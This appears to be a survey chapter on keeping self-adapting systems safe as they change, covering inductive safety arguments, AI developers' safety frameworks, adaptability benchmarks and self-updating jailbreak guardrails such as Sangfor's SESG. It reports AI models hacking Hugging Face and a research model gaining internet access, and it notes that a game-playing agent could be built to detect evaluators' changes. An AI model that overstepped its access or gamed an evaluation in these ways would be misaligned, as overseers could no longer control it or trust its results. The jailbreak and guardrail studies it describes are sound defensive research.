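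Gheibi and Weyns add a second learning layer, in an approach they call lifelong self-adaptation. This layer collects data from the running system, compares it with the known classes and shows any new classes to a person, who ranks all the classes by desirability. The layer then updates the managing system's learned model to match.

The operator's ranking matters for safety because data can reveal a new pattern without showing whether it is desirable. For example, an attacker might jam some radio links so that configurations that avoid a particular sensor appear to work best. An operator who knew that this sensor guarded a laboratory door could rank those configurations low. But the operator sees only what the layer displays, and might not notice that the improvement depends on leaving the door unguarded.

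*Lifelong Self-Adaptation* (2022), which introduced the approach, allows the learned models to change while the system runs but excludes changes to the rest of the managing system's software. The software that does the updating stays as designed, like the update manager in ActivFORMS.

### Passing a safety property to each new version

Engineers cannot examine versions of a process that do not exist yet, but they may be able to argue about all of them at once. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be the first version of the change-handling process, *P*<sub>1</sub> its successor, and so on. Let *I* be a property that every version should have. The argument needs two premises:

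$$I(P_0) \quad\text{and}\quad I(P_n) \Rightarrow I(P_{n+1}) \text{ for every } n$$

The first premise is that the original version, *P*<sub>0</sub>, has the property. The second is that a version with the property accepts only successors that also have it. If both are true, then by mathematical induction *P*<sub>1</sub> has the property because *P*<sub>0</sub> does, *P*<sub>2</sub> has it because *P*<sub>1</sub> does, and so on for every later version. An assurance case could then cover the process in twenty years' time without anyone having to predict what it will look like. Checking each new managing system against the original properties, as Weyns and Iftikhar do, is a practical step in this direction.

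The property *I* must require that the heater's updater install only safe controllers and accept only new updaters that also have *I*. If *I* covered only the installation of controllers, *P*<sub>1</sub> could satisfy it and still accept any new updater with a valid signature. *P*<sub>2</sub> might then install anything.

This self-reference causes trouble if the updater relies on formal proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) examines the problem. Before a program can approve a successor that reasons in the same logic, it seems to need a proof that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent logic of ordinary strength cannot prove this about itself in general. Engineers can avoid the difficulty by making every version submit its changes to one unchanging proof checker and justifying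 their trust in that checker separately, but this brings back a fixed core.

### How the inductive argument can fail

If *I* is the wrong property, every version will contain the same mistake. For example, if *I* includes the 90 °C limit, each new updater will preserve that limit even in heaters sold to nurseries. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* makes a similar point about machine-checked proofs in cryptography, which depend heavily on the statement of the theorem. Human experts often have to check that the statement matches what people meant, because the proof checker cannot.

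A rule that protects *I* can also prevent anyone from correcting it. If *I* requires the updater to accept only updates signed with scheme A, a version that uses scheme B violates *I*, so the updater must reject the migration. The engineers could define *I* more broadly, requiring the updater to accept only updates that the manufacturer has authorised. This would permit the migration, but a program cannot check authorisation directly. Someone has to judge that a B signature is now better evidence of authorisation than an A signature. Changing *I* therefore requires a person or body whose authority does not come from *I*.

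The argument can also fail if the engineers left a threat out of their model. In ActivFORMS, they check the managing system against simplified stand-ins for the sensors and the network, and the guarantees cover only the situations these stand-ins produce. If the stand-ins never send false readings, every version could pass its checks and still act on false readings from an attacker.

Finally, the checks themselves are imperfect. Suppose each change to the process has a 1 per cent chance of being bad and getting through, independently of the others. The chance that none of 50 changes was bad is

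$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

or about 60 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that all 50 were good, the company would need an error rate of about 0.1 per cent, ten times lower. Showing that a check is that reliable would take thousands of trials, and few companies change their procedures that often.

The assumption of independence is probably too optimistic when the change-handling process itself changes. Unlike a bad change to a heater, which may affect only that heater's behaviour, a bad change to the process can weaken the checks on every later change.

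Regular outside audits could help a great deal. Suppose an independent team reviews the process after every ten changes and has a 90 per cent chance of finding and reversing whatever went wrong in that group. The chance that a group of ten leaves a fault behind falls from about 9.6 per cent to 0.96 per cent, and the chance that no fault remains after 50 changes rises to

$$(1 - 0.0096)^5 \approx 0.95$$

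The audit works only if it does not rely on the checks it is examining. A fault could also do harm before the next audit.

### Changing the rules for automated vehicles

People and institutions can follow the same pattern. Perren (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for the UK Department for Transport, proposes a procedure for changing Britain's planned safety scheme for automated vehicles. The scheme would approve vehicles, authorise their use and monitor them on the road. The procedure is for changing the scheme's rules, not particular vehicles.

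One of the report's examples is a finding that a large share of vehicles' rule violations happen near zebra crossings. The response would have six steps:

1. **Identify and plan:** a named change owner proposes that vehicles pass more tests involving pedestrians at crossings before approval.
2. **Assess:** the owner estimates the safety benefit, the cost to regulators and manufacturers, and any new dangers, such as rushed redesigns.
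3. **Review:** a change control board considers the proposal. It could include the regulators, an independent investigator, manufacturers, academics and groups such as cyclists' associations.
4. **Test:** the owner tries the new requirement in simulation or with a few manufacturers.
5. **Implement:** the regulators update the rules and tell everyone affected.
6. **Monitor and close:** they check whether the violations decrease, and revise or reverse the change if it causes serious problems.

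Perren also says that before changing the scheme, the owner should establish whether it has a gap or a manufacturer has broken the existing rules. The case for change is stronger if the same problem appears in vehicles from several manufacturers, though a problem in one fleet may be enough if it could spread to others. Manufacturers can contribute their own investigations, but Perren warns that they may prefer to blame the regulator's rules.

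A change manager oversees the procedure and has to approve every change. At least one other body also has to approve it, depending on what the change affects:

| What the change affects | Approval needed besides the change manager's |
|---|---|
| Performance requirements for vehicles | Approval authority |
| Manufacturers' documents and processes | Approval authority |
| Operators' documents and processes | Authorisation authority |
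| Vehicle approval | Approval authority |
| Authorisation | Authorisation authority |
| Monitoring of vehicles in use | In-use regulator |

The last row is a weak point because the change manager would work for the in-use regulator, so one organisation could provide both of the required approvals for a change to its own monitoring. If it decided to collect less data about near misses, for example, it would also have less data to discover if this was a mistake. The board would give others a chance to object, and Perren advises seeking everyone's agreement where applicable, but the table does not require that agreement.

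The change manager also decides how strictly to follow the procedure. Perren wants minor changes to go through quickly and acknowledges that a relaxed procedure leaves less of a record. A new attack on vehicles would create pressure to skip steps, even when the change needed was not minor. The regulator could reduce this danger by deciding in advance which steps it may postpone in an emergency and how soon afterwards it must complete them.

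Perren's examples of possible changes range from test scenarios to the regulators' responsibilities, but do not include the change-control procedure itself. Some parts of the scheme are in legislation, so changing them would need consultation and a formal amendment. Changes to the rest would depend on the organisations that run the scheme.

### AI developers' safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable AI models have more freedom to change their own rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety framework as a company's plan for assessing and reducing the risks of all its most capable systems. A framework usually sets capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Companies write the thresholds they have to meet and can usually change them.

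Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal safety group reviews proposed amendments to the framework and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

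Incidents put OpenAI's rules under pressure in 2026. In July, its models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in late August OpenAI reported that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios' "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules..." (August 2026). Two weeks later, it said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It still planned to release Astra broadly but would at first restrict the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

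OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited internet access. Its "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) describes the rules that followed. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and it reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release.

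These amendments tighten the rules, and OpenAI made them within months of the incidents, probably faster than a regulator could have. The 35-second figure is also specific enough for an outsider to test. But OpenAI could use the same power to loosen the rules just as quickly.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the board of directors to approve any amendment, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint some of the directors. Anthropic publishes a log of the changes. In May 2025, it amended the security standard for its next level of models to no longer cover threats from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released the first model that had to meet that standard. A larger revision in February 2026 dropped a commitment to pause development if the company could not show that its safeguards were adequate.

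Anthropic may have had good reasons for both amendments. A company can discover that a threshold was unrealistic or that a safeguard brought too little benefit to justify keeping it. But an outsider who reads only that a model complies with the policy cannot tell whether the company improved the model or relaxed the policy. Buhl and colleagues partly address this problem by requiring a safety case to justify the framework as well as compliance with it. If a developer raised a threshold, its next safety case would have to explain why models just below the new threshold were safe enough.

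If AI developers followed the requirement of Weyns and colleagues to update the argument first, they would publish their justification before releasing a model under the new rule. The law has so far required less. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives large developers 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and their reasons for changing it, and does not require anyone outside the company to agree.

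A regulator could let developers tighten their rules at once but require independent review before they loosen them. An attacker with influence over the process would usually want weaker rules, and so would a company behind schedule. However, some changes are hard to classify as tightening or loosening. A developer might replace a slow human review with an automatic monitor that catches more attacks of known kinds but fewer of new kinds, and the reviewers would have to decide which mattered more.

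## How the ability to adapt can be measured before deployment

Reviewers choosing between a slow human check and a fast automatic one want to know which will cope better with attacks nobody has seen yet. A regulator comparing two self-adaptive heaters has the same problem. Ordinary tests measure performance under particular conditions, but a score for adaptability would have to cover how a system performs once those conditions change, how long it takes to recover, and what goes wrong in the meantime.

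### When one system is more adaptive than another

Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, build on earlier work to define such a comparison formally. Let *S* be a system, *E* an environment and *γ* a goal. They write *S* ⊗ *E* for the system operating in that environment, and the symbol ⊨ means that the combination meets the goal. An adaptation domain *A* is a set of pairs, each made up of an environment and a goal. A system can adapt to *A*, written *S* ⊩ *A*, if it meets the goal in every pair:

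$$S \Vdash A \iff S \otimes E \models \gamma \ \text{ for every } (E, \gamma) \in A$$

A second system *S*′ is then at least as adaptive as *S* if

$$S \Vdash A \;\Rightarrow\; S' \Vdash A \ \text{ for every } A \text{ under consideration}$$

*S*′ is at least as adaptive as *S* if it copes with every set of environments that *S* copes with. Suppose one heater keeps its water below 90 °C when the inflow is very cold and when it is very slow. A second heater does the same and also copes with a faulty thermometer, so it is at least as adaptive. If the second heater instead overheated when the inflow was very slow, neither would rank above the other, however many other conditions the second one handled.

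Under this definition, adaptability depends only on results, so a heater with a hard-wired cut-off that never changes its settings may count as more adaptive than one that retunes itself every hour. This suits safety well enough, since the aim is to prevent scalding by whatever method works. Speed matters only if the goal includes a time limit.

Real systems seldom line up this neatly. Cámara, de Lemos and colleagues (2013), in *Architecture-based resilience evaluation for self-adaptive systems*, tested three strategies for a news website that becomes slow when too many people visit. The site can start more servers or send pages without pictures. The researchers ran each scenario 30 times and estimated the probability that the response time would fall below 1 second within 10 seconds:

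| What happens | Simple strategy | Smarter strategy | Sophisticated strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic only | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| The new server crashes while starting | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| The new server becomes overloaded | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Another server becomes overloaded during the start | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The switch to text-only pages fails | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Load rises on the server that is switching to text | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
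| Load rises on another server during the switch | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

If the goal is a probability of at least 0.5, the sophisticated strategy succeeds wherever the smarter one does, so it ranks higher. The simple strategy can't be ranked against either, because it alone copes with an overloaded new server but fails in three scenarios where both of the others succeed. If the goal rises to 0.52, the sophisticated and smarter strategies can't be ranked against each other either, because only the smarter one meets the goal in the last row. Each figure comes from 30 runs, so the difference between 0.50 and 0.54 could easily be due to chance.

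Testing more scenarios makes a ranking harder to establish, because an added scenario can break a ranking but cannot restore one that another scenario has broken.

### Benchmarks with scripted changes

Developers can measure how well each system handles a fixed set of changes. Computer benchmarks traditionally use a workload, a standard set of tasks. *Benchmarking the Resilience of Self-Adaptive Systems*, an early call for better benchmarks, reported that there was no practical way to compare how well self-adaptive systems withstood change. Researchers have since added a changeload, a set of scripted scenarios in which the system or its environment changes while the tasks are running.

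Testers have to choose which changes to test. For the news website, Cámara and colleagues rated possible changes by probability and impact and kept those with a high enough combined score. They kept the crash of a server as it starts, which they considered unlikely but critical, and left out the crash of a different server at that moment, which they considered less likely and less serious. This is a sensible way to prepare for accidents, but an attacker who read the list could cause a change that the testers left out.

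*Empirical Resilience Evaluation of an Architecture-based Self-Adaptive Software System* (Cámara, Correia and colleagues, 2014) describes a larger experiment, which compared two versions of industrial software that collects data from wind and solar equipment, made by the company Critical Software. Both versions request data from the devices through small processes called pollers, and can start more pollers when devices respond slowly. In the original version, the code that decides when to do this is scattered among the components it manages, while in the new version a separate controller called Rainbow decides, running on another machine.

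Each run lasted 40 minutes and had 100 simulated devices:

1. For 10 minutes, everything worked normally.
2. For the next 10 minutes, a quarter of the devices responded 2 seconds late. In one scenario the delay was 30 seconds, which amounts to a failure.
3. In 11 of the 13 scenarios, the researchers also made part of the software fail while it was adapting to the slow devices.
4. For the last 20 minutes, the devices worked normally again.

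With 13 scenarios, two versions and 30 repetitions, this came to 780 runs. The researchers measured how long each version took to restore acceptable performance and the share of the measured period in which performance was acceptable, which they call availability. Some of the results were:

| Scenario | Recovery, original | Recovery, Rainbow | Availability, original | Availability, Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
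| Slow devices only | 243 s | 80 s | 19% | 84% |
| The component that saves data also crashes | 357 s | 54 s | 11% | 86% |
| The mechanism for removing pollers also fails | 362 s | 88 s | 15% | 45% |
| The mechanism for adding pollers also fails | Never | Never | 0% | 0% |

Cámara and colleagues give two reasons for Rainbow's advantage. Rainbow measures performance directly, while the original infers it from the length of a queue, so it reacts late. Rainbow also keeps running when a component crashes, whereas a crash in the original can take down the adaptation code too. In some scenarios, Rainbow recovered faster from slow devices combined with an extra failure than from slow devices alone, because the worse conditions led it to add pollers more aggressively. A tester therefore can't assume that a system that survives a severe disturbance will do at least as well in a milder one.

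Neither version recovered in 6 of the 13 scenarios. The original did better on cost in two. When the database crashed, for example, Rainbow treated the lack of new data as slow performance and kept all its extra pollers running. If the only goal is to recover within ten minutes, Rainbow meets it in every scenario where the original does, so the formal ordering ranks Rainbow higher. If the system must also shut down pollers it no longer needs, that ranking no longer holds.

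This is good evidence that Rainbow handles these 13 changes better. The researchers had no field data on how often such changes occur and relied on experts to choose them. They also left out failures of the Rainbow controller itself, which might be the most attractive target for an attacker.

### Why a single score can mislead

It is tempting to reduce all this to one number. Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025), in *RESMETRIC*, describe a tool that calculates many such numbers from a record of performance over time. A popular one is the area under the performance curve. Suppose a service normally handles every request. In one incident it handles only 20 per cent for an hour, and in another it handles 90 per cent for 8 hours. The losses are

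$$80 \times 1 = 80 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10 \times 8 = 80$$

percentage-point hours, so the two incidents score the same. An emergency call centre would much prefer the second.

Koenig and colleagues also tried to score "antifragility", the tendency of a system to handle disruptions better over time. They used results from software that identifies gases in pipes as its sensors wear out. The highest score went to a model that nobody had updated, although its accuracy stayed below 80 per cent and got worse. A version that kept learning was far more accurate but got the lowest score. A system can score well by improving from one disruption to the next, even if it performs poorly throughout. With a different method of deciding where each disruption began and ended, the learning version had only one disruption, so the tool could not score it.

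Weyns and colleagues propose separate criteria for comparing methods of perpetual assurance, which produce evidence throughout a system's life:

| Aspect | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the method handles changing goals and components, incomplete models, competing aims, new patterns of use, and changes of adaptation strategy |
| Basis of the evidence | Past data, predictions, both together, or human judgement |
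| Stringency | Whether the justification is strong enough for the system's purpose, from statistics to formal proof |
| Performance | Time, computing resources, and the range of problems the method can handle |

One proposal is to try assurance methods on a simulated health service for patients at home. The simulated changes range from the failure of one alarm service to a request for a new kind of service, but none is an attack. Most of the criteria are for judging the assurance method, not how well the system adapts. One criterion, however, applies to any test of adaptability. It is that researchers who rely on past data should assess whether the past is a good guide to the future and, if it is, quantify how good.

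### Six things to measure

For a changing threat, a practical set of measures follows an attack from its first success to the working fix, and then looks at what the fix cost:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | Time from the first successful attack until someone or something recognises it |
| Time to close the gap | Time from then until a fix works on the systems in use |
| Harm meanwhile | Number of successful attacks before the fix, and the damage they do |
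| Loss of protection against old threats | Share of earlier attacks that work again after the fix |
| Wrongly blocked use | Share of legitimate requests that the system refuses after the fix |
| Human effort | Hours of skilled work for each new threat |

The starting point of each measurement matters because it determines which delays are counted. Settling time runs from when the need for adaptation is detected until the system reaches the desired state, so a heater that takes three weeks to detect an attack and five minutes to respond has a settling time of five minutes. Cheng and colleagues, who discuss this measure, insist on taking it in the managed system. This is sensible because the managing system may record a change as complete while the water is still too hot.

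A check can also go out of date before the fix takes effect. *Approved Too Late* (2026) replays logged adaptations from five test systems and measures how often the verdict would have changed a set number of steps later. Developers who measure response time only up to a fix's approval would miss this problem.

Noticing a threat has some value even when the system cannot fix the problem. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a simulated mission in which a system scores 1 for recognising an unexpected change and completing the task, 0.5 for recognising it and safely aborting, and 0 for failing. Medical or industrial testers could give similar credit for a safe shutdown, as long as they also count unnecessary shutdowns.

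Human effort limits how many threats a company can handle. If each threat takes 200 hours of work and a team has 150 hours a week, the team can handle three new threats every four weeks. If an attacker produces one a week, the team will keep falling further behind, even if it did well in a test with a single threat.

### What a slow response costs

The first two measures largely determine the third. If attackers make *a* attempts an hour and a proportion *p* succeed until the gap closes after *T* hours, then

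$$\text{successful attacks} = a \times p \times T$$

With 100 attempts an hour and 50 per cent success, closing the gap in 20 hours or in 14 days gives

$$100 \times 0.5 \times 20 = 1{,}000$$

$$100 \times 0.5 \times (14 \times 24) = 16{,}800$$

The time *T* includes the time taken to notice the attack. If 10 of the 14 days pass before anyone recognises it, a team that makes repairs twice as fast still takes 12 days in total. The team would often do better to spend the money on detection.

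A partial fix can help a great deal. If the operator restricts the service after 20 hours so that only 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and the permanent fix arrives on day 14, the total number of successful attempts is 1,000 + 5 × 316 = 2,580, about 85 per cent lower than with no restriction.

The formula assumes a steady rate of attack, but successful methods tend to spread. If attempts started at 100 an hour and doubled every two days, the 20-hour response would allow about 1,160 successes and the 14-day response about 440,000. That is nearly 400 times as many, compared with 17 times as many at a steady rate.

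A fast fix can lose this advantage by weakening older defences. In the steady case, closing the gap in 20 hours prevents 15,800 successful attacks. Suppose the fix also lets 5 per cent of attempts at an old attack succeed, and attackers try it 100 times an hour. The 5 extra successes an hour would cancel the benefit in 3,160 hours, or a little over four months. Gabor and colleagues recommend keeping valid test scenarios from earlier stages of development and running them again on later versions, which would reveal such a loss.

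### Testing on threats the system has not seen

All these measures need a threat that is new to the system under test. Testers can get one by withholding whole families of threats or everything after a certain date, or by hiring people to attack the system.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, took the first approach in a programme called SAIL-ON, which tested how game-playing AI systems respond to changes in their world. *Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the tests that used Monopoly. The evaluators kept a library of 45 to 50 changes secret from the teams that built the players. In a typical 40-game tournament, the rules might change at game 10 and stay changed. For example, an expensive property might become its own colour group, so that its owner could build on it without buying its neighbour. A player had to signal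 when it detected the change, and it could not stop to retrain. The evaluators compared its share of wins before the change, after it, and again near the end of the tournament, when it had had time to adjust.

*NovelGym* (2024) uses a similar sequence and measures performance immediately after the change and again after a period of adaptation. The two measurements distinguish a system that the change barely affected from one whose performance fell and then recovered.

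Testers who withhold only one kind of change can misjudge how well a system adapts, because its results can vary widely between kinds. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluation of a Monopoly-playing agent. The agent's detection score was 90 per cent for easy changes to the attributes of existing objects, such as colours or prices, but 32 per cent for hard changes to how the game represents things. Yet it won 82 per cent of games after those hard changes, compared with 76 per cent of ordinary games. After hard changes that involved new classes of object, it won only 29 per cent.

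The results of withholding families also depend on how the testers define a family. If two families of attack rely on the same trick, a system trained on one has effectively seen the other. The test can also include only families that somebody has already thought of. Kejriwal and Thomas add that such tests need some good faith, because a developer could program a player to look for technical signs that the evaluators have altered the game.

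Withholding attacks by date avoids disputes over which attacks belong to the same family. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts that trick an AI model into answering harmful requests) and 19,650 ordinary prompts, all dated from February to December 2023. They trained a guardrail, a separate model that screens an AI model's inputs or outputs, on the first month and tested it on the later ones without updating it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent over nine months. A test that mixed the months would have hidden this rise, because the training data would have included examples of the later methods.

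But this test measures how well a guardrail keeps up with jailbreaks written to beat other defences. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the guardrail or don't adjust to it, and they leave out attacks that unfold over several messages. The test can also be too easy if the guardrail builds on a language model whose training data includes material from after the cut-off date.

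The most realistic test uses a live team of attackers. Gabor and colleagues argue that an adaptive system needs an equally adaptive test, because a system trained on a fixed set of cases may learn to handle only those cases. In a live test, the attackers find a way in, the company's staff and software respond as they would in service, and the attackers then study the fix and try to get round it. Each round yields all six measures. Gabor and colleagues also want the data for the final test to overlap as little as possible with the scenarios used in development, so the company should hire different attackers for each.

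Live tests are expensive and hard to repeat. Two teams may find different weaknesses in the same system, so a company that does better than its competitor may have faced a weaker team. A team with three weeks and a fixed fee may stick to methods it knows, while a criminal group or foreign intelligence service can spend a year on one idea. The defenders usually know that a test is under way, so they may answer an alert in ten minutes that would take them two days over a public holiday.

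### What fifteen successes can show

A live test might produce 15 new threats in a few months. Suppose the company handles all of them without failure, meaning that it closes each gap within its target time and without serious side effects. If the true failure rate were *p* and the trials were independent, the probability of 15 successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)<sup>15</sup>. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this record at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes the probability 5 per cent:

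$$(1-p)^{15} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

A company that fails on nearly one new threat in five would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing all 15 trials. A single failure would raise the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate to about 28 per cent.

Surgeons have the same problem when an operation has not yet caused a particular complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut called the rule of three: after *n* cases without the event, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. They advise using it only for more than 30 cases. With 15 it gives 20 per cent, slightly too high, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, note that the exact limit is not difficult to compute. The numbers of trials needed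 for stronger claims are discouraging:

| New threats handled without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Small samples also make it hard to compare products. If one company's product handles 15 out of 15 threats and another's handles 13 out of 15, the difference may be due to chance. If the two products were equally good and two of the 30 trials failed, both failures would occur in the second product's trials about 24 per cent of the time.

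The trials may also be less independent than they look. Suppose the 15 threats belong to five families, and a company that can handle one threat in a family can always handle the others. The test then amounts to five trials, and the upper limit rises from 18 to 45 per cent.

### When future threats differ from the sample

Even the 18 per cent limit is valid only if the test threats and future threats are, in effect, drawn at random from the same source. Engineers find this assumption hard to justify even without an attacker. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has operated safely through autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. They assume 90 per cent confidence that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one. In their numerical example, 1,000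 winter scenarios without a failure provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the new season is more dangerous.

Weather statistics can support the belief that summer driving is no harder, but a company has no similar evidence that next year's attackers will be no better than this year's. Suppose the company can handle 99 per cent of the kinds of threat that testers might draw. It would pass a test with 15 random threats 86 per cent of the time, and the 18 per cent limit would be correct for threats drawn the same way. But an attacker who finds the remaining 1 per cent will use nothing else, and the company will fail every time.

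Releasing a product gradually can provide more evidence than a test before deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer starts with a small deployment and expands it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. This limits the harm from ordinary faults while there is still little evidence. However, an attacker may hold back a new attack until the product is widely used, and the early months without incidents would then give the developer false confidence.

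### Testing the process instead of the threat

Supporters of such tests can reply that the tests measure the company's process for responding to threats, so the test threats need not resemble future ones. When a new threat appears, the same staff will read the alerts, the same engineers will write the fix and the same server will deliver it.

How far this holds depends on the step. The total response time is roughly

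$$T = T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{design}} + T_{\text{check}} + T_{\text{install}}$$

Installing a fix is much the same process whatever threat the fix addresses. If a manufacturer can send new gains to 10,000 heaters in six hours, it can probably do so whether the threat is a forged temperature reading or a flood of false commands. It can also practise with harmless updates as often as it likes, so it could run 299 trials. Some of the tests used to check a fix also stay the same, namely those for old threats and for wrongly blocked use.

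Noticing an attack and designing a fix depend much more on the threat. A company that found 15 attacks within a day may have found them because each left unusual temperatures in its records, and it could miss an attack that leaves none. Its engineers may have fixed all 15 by changing software, but the next threat might require a second thermometer in every heater. The company can learn little from the drill about how long that would take.

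The reply fails altogether when the threat disables the process of adapting. In the experiment on wind and solar equipment, Rainbow recovered in 51 to 88 seconds in seven scenarios, but it never recovered when the mechanism for adding pollers failed, because it had lost its means of responding. An attacker could try to cause the same kind of failure by blocking the update server or overwhelming the people who read the alerts. Testers can cover some of this by letting the live team attack the company's reporting channels, reviewers and update system as well as the product.

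## What tests of self-updating AI defences have found

Guardrails for language models give researchers many chances to watch a defence adapt. People keep finding jailbreaks that get past them, and Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that new techniques appear within days, while most guardrails stay as they were at release. A guardrail can therefore face a dozen new threats in a few months, some of them from real opponents. A guardrail failure also usually does less damage than a reactor or aircraft failure.

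Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tested a widely used frozen guardrail on 100 plainly worded harmful requests, and it blocked 72 per cent. When they disguised the same requests in three ways absent from its training data, it blocked 50, 20 or 12 per cent, depending on the disguise.

The guardrail that Piet and colleagues trained on a single month of prompts also got worse over time. Retraining it every week on its own labels for that week's prompts cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4 to 0.3 per cent, with 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts wrongly blocked. This worked because the jailbreaks in the data changed gradually. If the guardrail labelled a completely new attack as harmless, retraining would reinforce the mistake.

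In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers learn to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, rather than try to block every jailbreak in advance. Given one example of each jailbreak method, their best defence cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15.

### How Sangfor's guardrail updates itself

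The Chinese company Sangfor Technologies has used this general approach in a commercial product since April 2026. Its system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), updates a small guardrail model with 1.7 billion parameters. Ming and colleagues, some of whom work for Sangfor, describe six rounds of updates in detail. Three rounds dealt with new jailbreak techniques, in which someone disguises a request. The other three dealt with harmful subjects missing from the guardrail's training, such as promoting gambling.

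Sangfor's security team collects new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal exercises, research papers and online forums. New subjects mostly come to light through customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting through. SESG also searches live traffic for unfamiliar subjects. It represents the meaning of each conversation as a list of numbers, *x*, and calculates a novelty score:

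$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\bigl(1 - \cos(x, x_i)\bigr)$$

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>10</sub> are the ten most similar conversations in the training data, and the cosine is close to 1 when two conversations have nearly the same meaning. SESG keeps conversations that score higher than 99 per cent of the training data and groups similar ones together. It shows the security team any group of at least 30, so a threat that appeared in only 20 conversations would not reach the team this way. The team decides whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

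After the team confirms a threat, such as the promotion of gambling, the round continues as follows:

1. **Describe:** the team writes down what separates promoting gambling from discussing it, and adds at least 30 examples.
2. **Generate:** three large language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The harmless ones also concern gambling, so the guardrail cannot simply learn to block the subject.
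3. **Check:** SESG checks the format and label of each example against the team's description, and replaces those that fail. For a new jailbreak technique, it also checks that the examples cover ten categories of harm.
4. **Select:** the current guardrail judges each example eight times. SESG keeps every example that the guardrail ever gets wrong or is unsure about, and a smaller sample of the rest.
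5. **Retrain:** SESG trains a new guardrail from the original base model, using the examples it kept from this round and all earlier ones.
6. **Test:** SESG compares the new guardrail with a fixed standard and decides whether to deploy it.

The sample of easy examples in step 4 matters because a guardrail tends to make the same kind of mistake on a new threat. Sangfor's original guardrail caught only 43 per cent of the harmful gambling requests, so most of its mistakes were harmful requests it failed to catch. When Ming and colleagues trained a version on the difficult examples alone, it wrongly blocked 8.8 per cent of harmless requests about gambling. Adding the easy examples reduced that rate to 1.5 per cent.

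### The standard for redeployment

SESG decides whether to deploy a guardrail by its F1 score, which counts both missed threats and wrongly blocked requests:

$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of harmful requests the guardrail blocks, *FN* the number it misses, and *FP* the number of harmless requests it blocks. A guardrail that blocked 380 of 400 harmful requests and 20 of 400 harmless ones would score 95.

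A new guardrail must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, SESG generates fresh training data. If it fails in any other way, SESG gives it extra training focused on its mistakes. According to Ming and colleagues, people act at only two points in a round: they confirm the threat at the start, and they take over after two failures. The paper also mentions a release review but does not describe it.

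### How much time it saves

A round takes about 16 hours: 2 for people to confirm and describe the threat, 5 to generate data, 3 to check and select it, and 6 to train the model. Two of the six rounds needed the extra training, which took another 8 hours.

Ming and colleagues compare this with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process, which is the elapsed time the security team needed to label examples by hand, train the guardrail, inspect its mistakes and repeat until it was good enough. The comparable figure for SESG is therefore its 16 to 24 hours of elapsed time, not its 2 hours of human effort. On these figures, SESG is between 1.7 and 5.6 times as fast. The researchers' summary that it takes roughly a fifth of the time fits only the slower manual cases.

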